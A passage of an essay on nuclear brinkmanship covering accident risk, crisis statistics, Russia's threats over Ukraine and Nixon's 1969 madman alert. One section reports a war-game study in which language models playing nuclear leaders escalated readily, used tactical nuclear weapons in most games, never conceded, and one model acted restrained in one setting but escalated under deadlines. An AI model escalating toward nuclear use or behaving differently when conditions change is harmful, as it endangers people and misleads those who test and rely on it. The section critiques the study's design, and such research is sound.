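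Self-control can fail when a leader panics or wants revenge, and even a calm leader may be misinformed. During the Cuban crisis, the United States hastily set up missile-warning radars facing south, which were prone to false alarms. Anger tends to make people accept more risk, while fear tends to make them more cautious, so the same incident could lead one leader to escalate and another to retreat.

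**Control of others** fails when someone else makes the decision. A commander may use nuclear weapons with or without authorization. In a limited war, one side may unknowingly cross a line that matters to the enemy, who then decides whether to escalate.

Pauly and McDermott illustrate this last source of risk with the siege of Fort William Henry in 1757. The French general Montcalm warned the British defenders that, once his cannon opened fire, he might not be able to restrain his Indigenous allies. The British surrendered a week later on a promise of safe passage. The allies, who had come for plunder and felt cheated by the terms, attacked the retreating column. Montcalm had used his lack of control over his allies as a threat, but it also prevented him from keeping his promise.

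The political scientist Scott Sagan puts more weight on organisations. His book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that complex, tightly coupled systems are bound to have accidents eventually, because faults interact in ways nobody foresaw and spread before anyone can stop them. In one of Sagan's examples, the fighters sent to meet the stray U-2 carried nuclear weapons because of a routine procedure, and no leader had decided that this flight needed them.

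The historian Marc Trachtenberg doubts that governments stumble into major wars. He argued that in July 1914 the politicians understood that general mobilisation meant war, and ordered it knowingly. If he is right, the First World War, the best-known example of a war caused by loss of control, was a deliberate choice. People often describe it as a war that nobody wanted, begun by mobilisation plans that the politicians could not stop.

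These views are easier to compare if we separate two probabilities: that a serious incident occurs, and that someone responds to it by escalating to nuclear war. If the first is 50 per cent on a given day and the second is 10 per cent, the risk of war that day is 5 per cent. Sagan's work mainly concerns the first probability, and Pauly and McDermott's the second. Trachtenberg's argument gives reason to think that the second is low when leaders do not want war. If it were zero, accidents would not lead to nuclear war, however many occurred.

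The two probabilities are not entirely separate, because organisations also affect what the decision-maker knows. A leader who launches after a false radar report has made a choice, but a fault in the warning system made launching seem necessary.

The Cuban missile crisis is too little evidence to determine how large the second probability is. The three incidents described above all ended without a nuclear response, but, as with Schelling's Russian roulette, surviving them reveals little about the odds.

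Psychology can also bias leaders' judgment in directions that are hard to predict. Pauly and McDermott cite a finding by the political scientist Robert Jervis that leaders tend to think an opponent is more united than it is. In October 1962, ExComm made the opposite mistake. The Presidium had approved both of Khrushchev's letters, but ExComm took the difference between them as a sign that hardliners had pressured him, or even that he had lost power.

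### When a machine takes part in the decision

A government could give up the choice of whether to retaliate by building a machine that does so automatically after an attack. Pauly and McDermott exempt such a "doomsday machine" from their argument, and note that the Russians came closest to building one. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet designers considered a system in which computers alone would order retaliation, but the one that entered service in 1985 kept a small crew in a deep bunker. The leadership could activate the system in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the crew lost contact with the leadership, the crew could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the remaining missiles.

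Even with this system, someone still had to decide whether to launch. The system also did little for Soviet bargaining power, because the government kept it secret. It may have made a hasty launch less likely, since leaders who trusted it had less reason to fire at the first warning. A publicly announced system might do more for bargaining power but less to prevent a hasty launch. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible because it reduces human control. That loss of control would also make a false alarm more dangerous.

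A machine might also advise a leader or choose between responses. Payne tested how current AI systems reason about such choices by having three large language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

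On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could differ from the one announced. Both players chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through conventional fighting to an all-out nuclear attack on cities.

The game also included accidents, much like the die in Schelling's chess game. If a player chose an option at or above nuclear signalling, the computer had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. The chance was greater if the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as high. Only the player whose move had changed knew that it was an accident.

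The models escalated readily. Payne reports that they used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games, although this figure seems to count every choice above a certain level, including some that were only threats. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level moves. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took, returning its forces to their starting positions, made up about 7 per cent of choices.

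All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. In one of those games, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical strikes that it called "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Pauly and McDermott stress the choice that follows an accident, but in this game the accident came after the choice and changed the action GPT-5.2 had ordered. A limited nuclear strike may seem controlled, but choosing one also means accepting the chance of a much larger strike.

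GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline, and it lost all four that it played against other models. When there was a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight games. Payne concludes that testing a model in one setting may give a misleading picture of how safe it is in another. GPT-5.2's rivals were also misled in several games, where they took its earlier restraint as a sign that it would not escalate, and lost.

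The experiment can't show that the deadline itself caused the change, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, each player learned that its enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat meant the overthrow of the player's government. The instructions for the games without deadlines warned instead that looking weak would cost a player its allies or encourage challengers. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all the findings firmly, and newer models have replaced the ones he tested. He also did not have people play the same game, so it is unclear how much of the escalation came from the models rather than the rules.

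The scoring is a more serious problem for studying brinkmanship. The player that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and enough territory won the game. The rules counted an all-out nuclear war as mutual destruction only if both players chose it on the same turn, so a player could win by destroying the other side's cities. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths carried no penalty. The catastrophe was therefore not fully shared, and a model trying to win had less reason to avoid it than Kennedy or Khrushchev did. A better test would make both players lose whenever either one started an all-out war.

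## Does the side that accepts more risk get its way?

In the simplest version of the theory, the side willing to run more risk outlasts the other and wins. This is hard to test, because outsiders cannot observe how much risk a government would accept, and inferring it from who won would make the theory true by definition. Researchers have therefore mostly studied things they can count, such as weapons, threats and crises.

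In the theory, a government with the larger arsenal may expect to suffer less in a nuclear war than its opponent would. Its d, the harm from disaster in Powell's formula, is then smaller and its resolve greater, so it should win more crises. Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (2023) noted that China's nuclear build-up has revived the belief in Washington that a larger arsenal would make the United States safer.

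### Counting crises and threats

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, started from brinkmanship theory and studied crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. He found twenty in the International Crisis Behavior dataset, a standard catalogue, and divided them into 52 "dyads", each recording how one state fared against one opponent. The state with more nuclear weapons won more often. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his later book, reports that superior states were over ten times more likely than inferior ones to achieve their basic goals. Superior states could still have failed often, because if inferior states succeeded 5 per cent of the time, a success rate just over 50 per cent would produce that ratio.

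A broader 2009 study by Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal covered 79 pairs of states from 36 crises in which at least one state had nuclear weapons. A nuclear state was more likely to prevail against a non-nuclear one, but the advantage shrank or disappeared when both had nuclear weapons. The nuclear state's advantage over a non-nuclear one is weak evidence about brinkmanship, because the nuclear danger in those crises falls mostly on the non-nuclear side.

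Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied threats instead of crises, using a dataset of 210 compellent threats of military force from 1918 to 2001. Nuclear-armed states were the challengers in fifty pairings with a target and got their way in ten, or 20 per cent. They found that threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states, and that having the larger arsenal did not help against a nuclear-armed target.

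In their 2017 book, Sechser and Fuhrmann explain this by arguing that a nuclear state making a demand rarely has a vital interest at stake and can usually carry out its threat with conventional forces. Using nuclear weapons would also bring an enormous international backlash. The state's opponent therefore has little reason to believe that it would use them.

Fanlo and Sukin (2023), in *The Disadvantage of Nuclear Superiority*, reexamined the crisis data to see whether the size of the gap between arsenals mattered. Between states with similar arsenals, the one with more weapons tended to win. When arsenals were very unequal, superiority gave no advantage, and LSE, Sukin's university, says in its summary of the work that a large stockpile may sometimes be a disadvantage. The explanation is that a much weaker state risks annihilation, so it normally gives in before a crisis begins. It stands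 its ground only if backing down would also threaten its existence, and it will then accept a great deal of risk.

Under Powell's formula, a weaker state can have more resolve than a superior one. Suppose the superior state gains 1 by winning (w = 1), loses nothing by submitting (s = 0) and loses 10 in a disaster (d = 10). Its resolve is about 9 per cent. If its weaker opponent values winning equally but would lose 5 by submitting (s = 5) and 20 in a disaster (d = 20), the opponent's resolve is about 29 per cent, so it will accept roughly three times the risk.

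Fanlo and Sukin's result is therefore evidence against using arsenal size to measure resolve, but the more resolute side may still win. None of these studies measures resolve well enough to show whether it does.

### Why the results conflict

Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, notes that statistical studies of nuclear superiority have produced conflicting results. One reason is that the studies count different things. A crisis may involve a demand for change, a threat meant to deter, both or neither, so winning a crisis is not always the same as succeeding at compellence. A state that successfully defends the status quo may count as a winner in Kroenig's data, but the episode would not appear among Sechser and Fuhrmann's compellent threats.

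Most of the cases also lack a nuclear threat. In *Compelling with the Bomb?* (2024), a draft of an article published in 2026, Downes and Glaser searched the datasets for demands backed by an open or implied threat to use a nuclear weapon. They found such demands in 12 per cent of the fifty pairings with a nuclear challenger in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, 17 per cent of Kroenig's cases and 6 per cent of Beardsley and Asal's.

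Kroenig's side of the debate replies that a nuclear arsenal affects a crisis even if nobody mentions it. Sechser and Fuhrmann tested this claim, which they describe in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book, and found no support for it, though they accept that their statistics do not test explicit nuclear threats. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a discussion of the book, compares the problem to drivers obeying a traffic officer who happens to carry a gun, which probably has nothing to do with why they turn left.

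When Downes and Glaser kept only the cases with a nuclear compellent threat, they were left with ten threats since 1945:

| Year | Threat by and against | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States, Japan | Surrender unconditionally | Success |
| 1956 | Soviet Union, Britain and France | Withdraw from the Suez Canal region | They withdrew, very likely for other reasons |
| 1958 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Failure |
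| 1961 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Failure |
| 1962 | United States, Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Success |
| June 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | Failure |
| August 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | Success |
| October 1969 | United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Failure |
| 1973 | United States, Egypt | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | Egypt did so, very likely for other reasons |
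| 2001–02 | India, Pakistan | End support for cross-border terrorism and hand over wanted men | Slight compliance, then failure |

Three successes in ten is a rate of 30 per cent, but small changes in coding change it a lot. Sechser and Fuhrmann's dataset counts Suez as a success because Britain and France did what the Soviet Union demanded. Downes and Glaser count it as a failure because they doubt that the threat caused them to comply. Counting it as a success would raise the rate to 40 per cent. The attack on Japan arguably does not belong in a test of brinkmanship, since Japan had no nuclear weapons and the nuclear danger was not shared. Leaving it out gives two successes in nine, or 22 per cent. Even if we accept all ten codings and treat the threats as a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent.

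Kroenig has more data points, but his 52 dyads come from only twenty crises, and one state's win and its opponent's loss are not separate pieces of evidence. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* goes further, arguing that such crises should not be treated as interchangeable because personalities and accidents decided their outcomes. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues more mildly that different nuclear crises work in different ways, so it is unsurprising that the findings change with the choice of cases and statistical model.

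### The crises that never happened

A dataset of crises leaves out the disputes that governments settled or avoided before they became crises. Suppose a state with a large arsenal has a hundred disputes with weaker neighbours. In eighty of them the neighbour gives way before anyone makes a threat. The other twenty become crises, and the stronger state wins five. A researcher who studies only the crises will find a success rate of 25 per cent, although the stronger state got its way in 85 of the hundred disputes.

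Selection can also make threats look more effective than they are. A state with a hundred opponents might threaten only the twenty it thinks will yield. If ten of them do, its recorded success rate is 50 per cent. If it had threatened all hundred and won no further concessions, the rate would have been 10 per cent.

Downes and Glaser doubt that many concessions are missing from the record for the first reason. A government that expects a nuclear threat has an incentive to wait, because the threat may never come, and if it does, the government can usually still concede. A concession large enough to justify a nuclear threat would also be easy to see, and they know of none. They are not persuaded that the United States recognised Communist China because China had acquired the bomb, since Washington also wanted to isolate the Soviet Union.

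The selection problem is central to their own theory. When states enter a crisis knowing that it might turn nuclear, those that care too little or are too weak tend to drop out early. The remaining states are closely matched, so their arsenals and interests no longer predict the winner, and the result depends on what each learns about the other during the crisis. If a nuclear threat comes as a surprise, the target has not yet taken the nuclear balance into account, so a large imbalance should help the threatener. Downes and Glaser (2026) keep this distinction in the published article, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, and illustrate it with Japan in 1945 and China in 1969. The argument is plausible, but with so few cases it is closer to an explanation of known results than a test against new ones.

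Sechser and Fuhrmann also checked whether nuclear states had failed because they made threats only in the hardest cases, and found no sign of it, although critics have questioned how the two scholars measured the stakes. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* examined the earlier question of which crises begin, and its findings also count against the view that superiority brings important advantages.

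The statistical evidence suggests that a larger nuclear arsenal does not reliably win concessions. But there is too little evidence to rule out that nuclear threats sometimes work when the stakes are very high. Sechser and Fuhrmann themselves accept the Cuban and Sino-Soviet cases as successes, though they call the Sino-Soviet one "feeble".

### Russia's threats over Ukraine

Russia has made a long series of threats during its war in Ukraine, for several purposes. When the full-scale invasion began on February 24, 2022, President Vladimir Putin warned that any country that interfered would face consequences unlike any in its history. Three days later he ordered Russia's nuclear forces into a "special mode of combat duty". On September 21, after Ukrainian troops had broken through in the Kharkiv region, he said that Russia would use all available means to defend its territory and that this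 was not a bluff. Nine days later he declared four Ukrainian regions, including Kherson, to be part of Russia. Perkovich (2026) reports in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* that German researchers compiled a 257-page index of Russian nuclear statements and the responses to them, which stops in June 2023.

Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* describes the Russian aim as coercing Ukraine and deterring the West. The annexations blurred the difference between coercion and deterrence, because once Putin called Kherson Russian soil, he could present a demand that Ukraine stop retaking its own land as a warning not to attack Russia. Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, had described how a state might seize territory and then rely on fear of nuclear escalation to keep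 others from taking it back.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, NATO governments sent no combat troops to fight Russia and refused Ukraine's request for a no-fly zone, which would have required them to shoot down Russian aircraft. This is consistent with successful nuclear deterrence, but it is much weaker evidence that Putin's nuclear threats that year added anything. Russia's arsenal was reason enough for caution without them, and President Biden had already ruled out sending American troops unilaterally in December 2021.

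Governments also held back weapons. In March 2022 the Pentagon rejected a Polish plan to pass MiG-29 fighters to Ukraine through an American base, saying that Russia might see it as escalation. The United States sent HIMARS rocket launchers that June but withheld ATACMS, a missile the launchers can fire up to 300 kilometres. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in July that one reason was to avoid heading towards a third world war. Germany and the United States did not agree to send their main battle tanks until January 2023, and that month Biden answered "no" when a reporter asked about F-16 fighters.

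Ukraine later received all of these. Poland and Slovakia sent MiG-29s in the spring of 2023. Ukraine first used ATACMS that October, about sixteen months after the launchers arrived, and received F-16s in the summer of 2024, about eighteen months after Biden's refusal. In November 2024 Biden allowed Ukraine to fire ATACMS into Russia.

It is uncertain how much of this delay Russia's threats caused. American officials also said that they had few ATACMS to spare, that Abrams tanks were difficult to maintain and that pilots needed months of training. Still, Sullivan's explanation and the Pentagon's statement about the MiGs show that fear of escalation was part of the decision. Such a delay is not a lasting concession, since the donors eventually did what Russia wanted to prevent. But it can matter a great deal in a war, and Russia had many months to move depots and build defences before it faced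 some of these weapons.

Russia's nuclear threats did not stop Ukraine from continuing its offensive towards Kherson after the annexation, or Western governments from arming it. Russian troops left the city in November 2022. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so it should have been an easy target if nuclear threats could force a government to give up territory. *The Kremlin Frightens with Nuclear War* (2026), a commentary in the Ukrainian outlet ZAXID.NET, points out that the United States and the Soviet Union also failed to impose their aims on non-nuclear opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan. The commentary also says that Ukraine has been saying since 2025 that it would accept the current front line as the dividing line under a ceasefire. Conventional fighting alone could explain this large concession, because Russian troops already hold the land.

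### How close was autumn 2022?

American officials took Russia's nuclear threats seriously, even though its retreat from Kherson might suggest that the threats were empty. On October 6, 2022, Biden said that the world had not faced the prospect of "Armageddon" since the Cuban missile crisis. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in September 2024 that there had been a genuine risk in the autumn of 2022 that Russia might use tactical nuclear weapons, though he added that the West should not let such threats intimidate it unnecessarily. Bob Woodward reported in his 2024 book *War* that American intelligence had at one point put the chance of nuclear use at 50 per cent if Ukraine surrounded the Russian forces in Kherson.

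The 50 per cent estimate depended on a condition that never arose, because the Russian forces escaped across the Dnipro river, so we cannot tell from the outcome whether it was too high. The estimate also suggests that the danger lay in how a commander might act when facing the loss of thousands of troops, or in a leader who might panic, even if neither had planned to use a nuclear weapon when Putin made his speeches. This fits Pauly and McDermott's account of chance better than Schelling's mechanical accidents.

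The United States tried to make clear that the danger was mutual. Sullivan said publicly in September 2022 that Russia would suffer "catastrophic consequences" if it used nuclear weapons, and Burns repeated the warning to his Russian counterpart in Ankara that November. Both sides' deterrent threats may have worked, since NATO stayed out of the fighting and Russia used no nuclear weapon. But Russia had other reasons for restraint, including the objections of China and India, so the American warnings alone do not explain it.

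### The threats since 2024

In November 2024 Russia revised its nuclear doctrine. The new text allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatens the territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus, or to reports of a mass launch of cruise missiles and drones across the Russian border. Ukraine kept striking targets inside Russia, and in June 2025 its security services attacked Russian air bases with drones hidden in cargo trucks. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, and Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) presents the attack as a sign that the threat of nuclear retaliation is losing its power to prevent conventional attacks.

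The threats sharpened again in 2026. The Greek outlet LiFO (2026) reported that in February Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed, without evidence, that Britain and France were working to help Ukraine obtain a nuclear capability. Britain and Ukraine denied it. Putin said that Ukraine and its allies would regret pushing Russia too far. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, said that Russia could respond to a nuclear transfer with tactical nuclear weapons against targets in Ukraine and, if necessary, against the supplying countries.

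In August, Bloomberg quoted people close to the Kremlin as saying that Putin could consider using tactical nuclear weapons as a last resort, now that Moscow thought peace talks had reached a dead end. The Free Press Journal's *Russian President Vladimir Putin Could Use Tactical Nuclear Weapons In Ukraine* summarised the report and added that China and India had warned him against it, and that Russia was for now considering heavier conventional missile strikes. A report based on anonymous sources may reveal real discussions, or it may be a way of making a threat.

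By November the main demand was that Western governments make Ukraine stop its drone and missile strikes on Russia. In an article published on November 23, Medvedev asserted that Russia had a right, and in some cases a duty, to use nuclear weapons to protect its security. He added that Moscow had so far seen no direct need to use them, although Ukrainian and Western actions had already created situations in which the doctrine would permit it. OBOZ.UA (2026) reported that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged the article part of an information campaign and said that years of Ukrainian strikes had not increased the real likelihood of nuclear use. In December, *Krievijas kodolšantāža* (2026), published by the Latvian outlet nra.lv, argued that the threats had become predictable and were losing their effect as Western countries crossed one Russian "red line" after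 another.

To illustrate that argument with numbers, suppose a Western government at first thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Russia is serious, and that a serious Russia would have a 30 per cent chance of responding to each crossing with nuclear weapons. After five crossings without a nuclear response, the government should put the chance that Russia is serious at about 4 per cent.

The calculation assumes that all the crossings are alike, but in Ukraine they differed. Western governments went from supplying launchers to supplying longer-range missiles and then to allowing strikes inside Russia, in small steps months apart. Critics say the lack of retaliation shows that Russia was bluffing, and that earlier deliveries would have been safe and more useful. Defenders can answer that Russia may have tolerated each step because it was small. Both explanations fit the record, but neither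 shows what Putin would do if his army collapsed or Ukraine were about to retake Crimea, where Russia has much more at stake than it had in any of the West's steps so far.

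## Does it help a leader to seem mad?

Western governments could discount Russia's threats partly because they did not expect Putin to choose nuclear war over a military setback. The threats would have been harder to discount if he had seemed irrational. A leader using the madman strategy tries to gain concessions by appearing irrational enough to carry out a ruinous threat.

Daniel Ellsberg set out the idea that seeming mad can help a leader in "The Political Uses of Madness", a lecture he gave in Boston in 1959. His main example was Hitler, who gained territory without war in the 1930s because other governments believed he might start one. Schelling made the same point with a much smaller threat. If a man on your porch says he will stab himself unless you give him ten dollars, you are more likely to pay if his eyes are bloodshot.

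An opponent may believe even a threat to destroy both sides if he thinks the leader is too angry or obsessed to weigh the consequences. Pauly and McDermott count real failures of self-control among the sources of nuclear danger, and a leader who uses the madman strategy tries to appear to have lost self-control in this way.

### The promise to stop

Seeming mad makes a leader's threat easier to believe, but it also makes his opponent less likely to believe his assurance that complying will end the danger.

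Suppose that refusing a demand brings disaster with probability p, and that complying still leaves a probability q. Disaster costs the target D, and the concession costs it k. Refusing then costs pD on average and complying costs k + qD, so the target should comply only if

(p − q)D > k

Suppose D is 100 and k is 5. If the leader seems sane, the target might expect a 2 per cent chance of disaster after a refusal and none after a concession. The left side is then 2, and the target refuses. If the leader convinces the target that a refusal would bring a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the left side rises to 10 and the target complies. But a leader who seems generally unstable may be dangerous whatever the target does. If the chance of disaster is 10 per cent after a refusal and 8 per cent after a concession, the left side is 2 again. The target refuses, as it would if the leader seemed sane,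 but the risk it runs is now 10 per cent instead of 2.

The prospect of new demands also weakens the assurance. In September 1938 Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia, which he had called his last territorial demand in Europe. Six months later he occupied Prague. The two governments decided that concessions would not satisfy him and promised to defend Poland.

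According to the formula, a leader does better to seem irrational about one issue and reliable about everything else, because the target can then expect to be safe once it gives way on that issue.

### Nixon and the word "madman"

The best-known statement of the strategy comes from *The Ends of Power*, the 1978 memoir of H. R. Haldeman, President Richard Nixon's chief of staff. Haldeman recalled Nixon telling him during the 1968 campaign, "I call it the Madman Theory, Bob." In Haldeman's account, Nixon wanted North Vietnam to hear that he was obsessed with communism, that his aides could not restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. Nixon denied using the term. In *Richard Nixon's Secret Plan to Bring Peace to Vietnam*, the historian Jeremi Suri recounts asking Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, about the madman theory. Kissinger denied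 that there had ever been one.

Records from Nixon's presidency also provide evidence of the strategy, so the evidence does not depend on Haldeman's memory. The National Security Archive (2023), a research group that publishes declassified documents, posted a record of a 1972 conversation in which Kissinger told a Pentagon official that Nixon liked to "push so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think "we might be 'crazy'". A White House memorandum of March 1969 argued that the Soviet Union should worry that the Americans were "losing our patience and may get out of control".

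Nixon, who had been Eisenhower's vice president, saw the end of the Korean War as an example of a nuclear threat that worked. Eisenhower believed that a nuclear warning to China, passed through the Indian prime minister, had played a decisive part in ending the war. After he told President Johnson this in 1965, Johnson's officials searched the files and found only vaguer messages that someone could conceivably have read as a nuclear warning. The National Security Archive judges that other considerations mattered far more to Mao, so Nixon may have been copying a threat that had not worked.

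### From an ultimatum to an alert

In 1969 Nixon wanted North Vietnam to withdraw its troops from the South as American troops left, so that the South Vietnamese government would have a chance to survive. He thought Moscow could make Hanoi agree. In July he warned Hanoi through a French intermediary, Jean Sainteny, that he would resort to "measures of great consequence and force" if the Paris peace talks had produced no solution by November 1.

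American officers were meanwhile planning an attack, code-named Duck Hook, which at first involved mining the port of Haiphong and grew to include heavy bombing. A September paper listed two options for using nuclear weapons, against mountain passes into Laos and against railways to China. Kissinger told his staff that he refused to believe "a little fourth-rate power" had no breaking point, according to another document from the National Security Archive.

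On September 27 Kissinger met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002) describes how Nixon telephoned during the meeting, as he and Kissinger had arranged, so that Kissinger could tell Dobrynin that the train had left the station and was heading down the tracks.

Nixon then called off the attack. Opponents of the war had planned huge demonstrations for October 15 and mid-November, and he feared how they would react if he escalated between those dates. His Defense Secretary, Melvin Laird, criticised a closely related plan by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warning that it might not be decisive, could lose more than 100 aircraft in five days and could bring a confrontation with the Soviet Union. Instead of attacking, Nixon ordered a worldwide alert of American forces. Kissinger asked the Pentagon for actions that would convince Moscow that the United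 States was "getting ready for any eventuality on or about 1 November 1969".

### The alert of October 1969

The alert ran from October 13 to 30 under the name "Joint Chiefs of Staff Readiness Test". Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, stopped training flights so that it could prepare more aircraft for war. It resumed the flights on October 18 and stopped them again on October 25. The Navy kept as many missile submarines at sea as it could, sent ships into the Gulf of Aden and shadowed Soviet merchant ships bound for Haiphong. B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew from October 27 in an operation called Giant Lance.

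The orders gave planners little room. In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)* (1969), General Earle Wheeler wrote that the signals should be "discernible to the Soviets but not threatening", although he also wanted them to grow more intense over two weeks. The official alert level (DEFCON) stayed the same. Planners considered extra reconnaissance flights near the Soviet Union but rejected them because they might cause an incident.

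The White House hid the operation from the public and from allies. It did not tell the officers who carried it out, including the regional commanders, why Nixon had ordered it. On November 6, after the operation ended, Wheeler wrote to Laird that its success was difficult to measure because "the objectives of the test are unknown".

Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, concluded that the operation was both ineffective and dangerous, "the worst of all worlds". One danger was an accident with the bombers. SAC had ended routine flights with nuclear weapons after a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland in January 1968. The Giant Lance bombers also had to refuel in the air. Suri describes 18 of them racing towards the Soviet border, but the order that Burr and Kimball published put them in an orbit over eastern Alaska. A crash or a Soviet misunderstanding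 was therefore more likely than bombers straying over Soviet territory.

The president also had limited control over the military. According to *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, officials resisted or ignored some of his orders, while commanders carried out others more vigorously than he had intended, in ways that suited their own organisations. Such behaviour can create the uncontrolled risk that Schelling described. But commanders who do not know a signal's purpose cannot judge which actions would make it clearer and which would only make it more dangerous.

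A scheduled exercise called High Heels added another hazard. It would have sent commands around the world practice messages about using nuclear weapons while real forces were on alert. An intelligence official warned that the Soviet Union might intercept such a message, connect it with the movements it could see, and conclude that the United States was preparing for war. Laird wanted to postpone the alert, but Kissinger refused, so Laird confined the exercise to officials in the Washington area.

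### What Moscow and Hanoi did

The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that, a week into the alert, Laird's staff wanted to know whether Moscow or Hanoi had noticed anything and whether the risks were manageable. Kissinger was not confident either. On October 20 he told Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, that there was a 30 per cent chance of success. Eighty minutes later he gave another friend a figure of 10 per cent for "something we are doing", apparently the same operation.

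The CIA's *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests* (1969) found no sign of acute Soviet concern and no mention of the US alert in Soviet or Chinese news media or diplomacy. Two Soviet warships had turned round in the Red Sea, but the CIA thought they were reacting to three American ships nearby and perhaps to a coup in Somalia. China had also gone on alert. The analysts could not tell whether the cause was the United States, the Soviet Union or something else, so a signal meant for one country might have frightened another. The memorandum is dated October 27, the day the Giant Lance nuclear flights began, so it contains little about Soviet reactions to them.

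The National Security Archive found no mention of Nixon's secret nuclear alert in the memoirs of Soviet officials. Dobrynin showed no knowledge of it when he met an American official a few days after it ended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War*. The Archive says the alert changed neither Moscow's policy on Vietnam nor Hanoi's position in Paris. Nixon did not carry out the attack he had threatened for November 1, and the United States did not reach a peace agreement with North Vietnam until January 1973.

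Nixon may nevertheless have managed to seem unstable. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Nixon's Madman Theory Was Not the Vietnam War's Only Test Case* quotes Suri's account of Dobrynin's report to Moscow that Nixon was "unable to control himself even in a conversation with a foreign ambassador", and concludes that the Soviet leaders believed the act. But Dobrynin saw Nixon on October 20, a week before the bombers took off, and his remark is about Nixon's manner in conversation. Even if the Soviet leaders came to think Nixon unstable, they did not give him the help he wanted.

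### A disputed purpose

Historians disagree about whether Vietnam was the reason for the alert. In a 2011 volume of documents, the State Department's historians wrote that the record "offers no definitive explanation". The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports the two explanations they considered. Nixon may have wanted to frighten Moscow into pressuring Hanoi, or to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China during the two countries' border dispute.

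The Vietnam explanation has more direct support. Haldeman wrote in his diary on October 17 that Kissinger had "all sorts of signal-type activity" under way to jar the Soviets and North Vietnam. The November 1 date in the Pentagon's instructions matches the ultimatum to Hanoi, and the Navy shadowed ships bound for Haiphong. The evidence for the other explanation is intelligence reports that Soviet leaders were considering an attack on Chinese nuclear sites, and an oblique remark in Kissinger's memoirs that the United States had "raised our profile somewhat" over those threats.

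The alert may have had both aims. If one was to deter a Soviet attack on China, the alert did not obviously fail, since no attack came. But the Soviet Union and China opened border talks on October 20, which gave Moscow another reason to hold back.

The dispute also helps explain why the alert was such a poor threat. Some SAC officers guessed that it concerned Vietnam, but a Soviet analyst who noticed the same movements would have had to work out what Nixon wanted and what would make him stop. Even a government that feared him could not have complied without knowing what he wanted.

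### Evidence from other leaders

In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), the political scientist Roseanne McManus tested whether a reputation for madness helps leaders. She used news reports to measure the strength of each leader's reputation, then compared it with how often other states challenged them and how they fared in crises. A reputation for madness was associated with weaker general deterrence, meaning that other states were more likely to challenge such leaders in the first place. In crises it sometimes hurt as well, but it seemed to help under some conditions.

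The formula would predict this weaker deterrence if other governments think a leader is dangerous whatever they do, because they then gain less safety by keeping the peace with him. The statistics cannot show that this is the reason. Journalists may also be quicker to call a leader mad when his country is already in conflict with theirs, so the conflict may partly explain his reputation.

In a 2019 article, McManus distinguished between kinds of apparent madness. A leader may weigh consequences sensibly but have extreme preferences, or he may not seem to weigh consequences at all. Either trait may appear on one issue or in everything he does. After studying Hitler, Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi, she argued that extreme preferences on a single issue help a leader most in bargaining. An opponent can satisfy such a leader, but a leader who ignores consequences on every issue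 might not respond to a concession.

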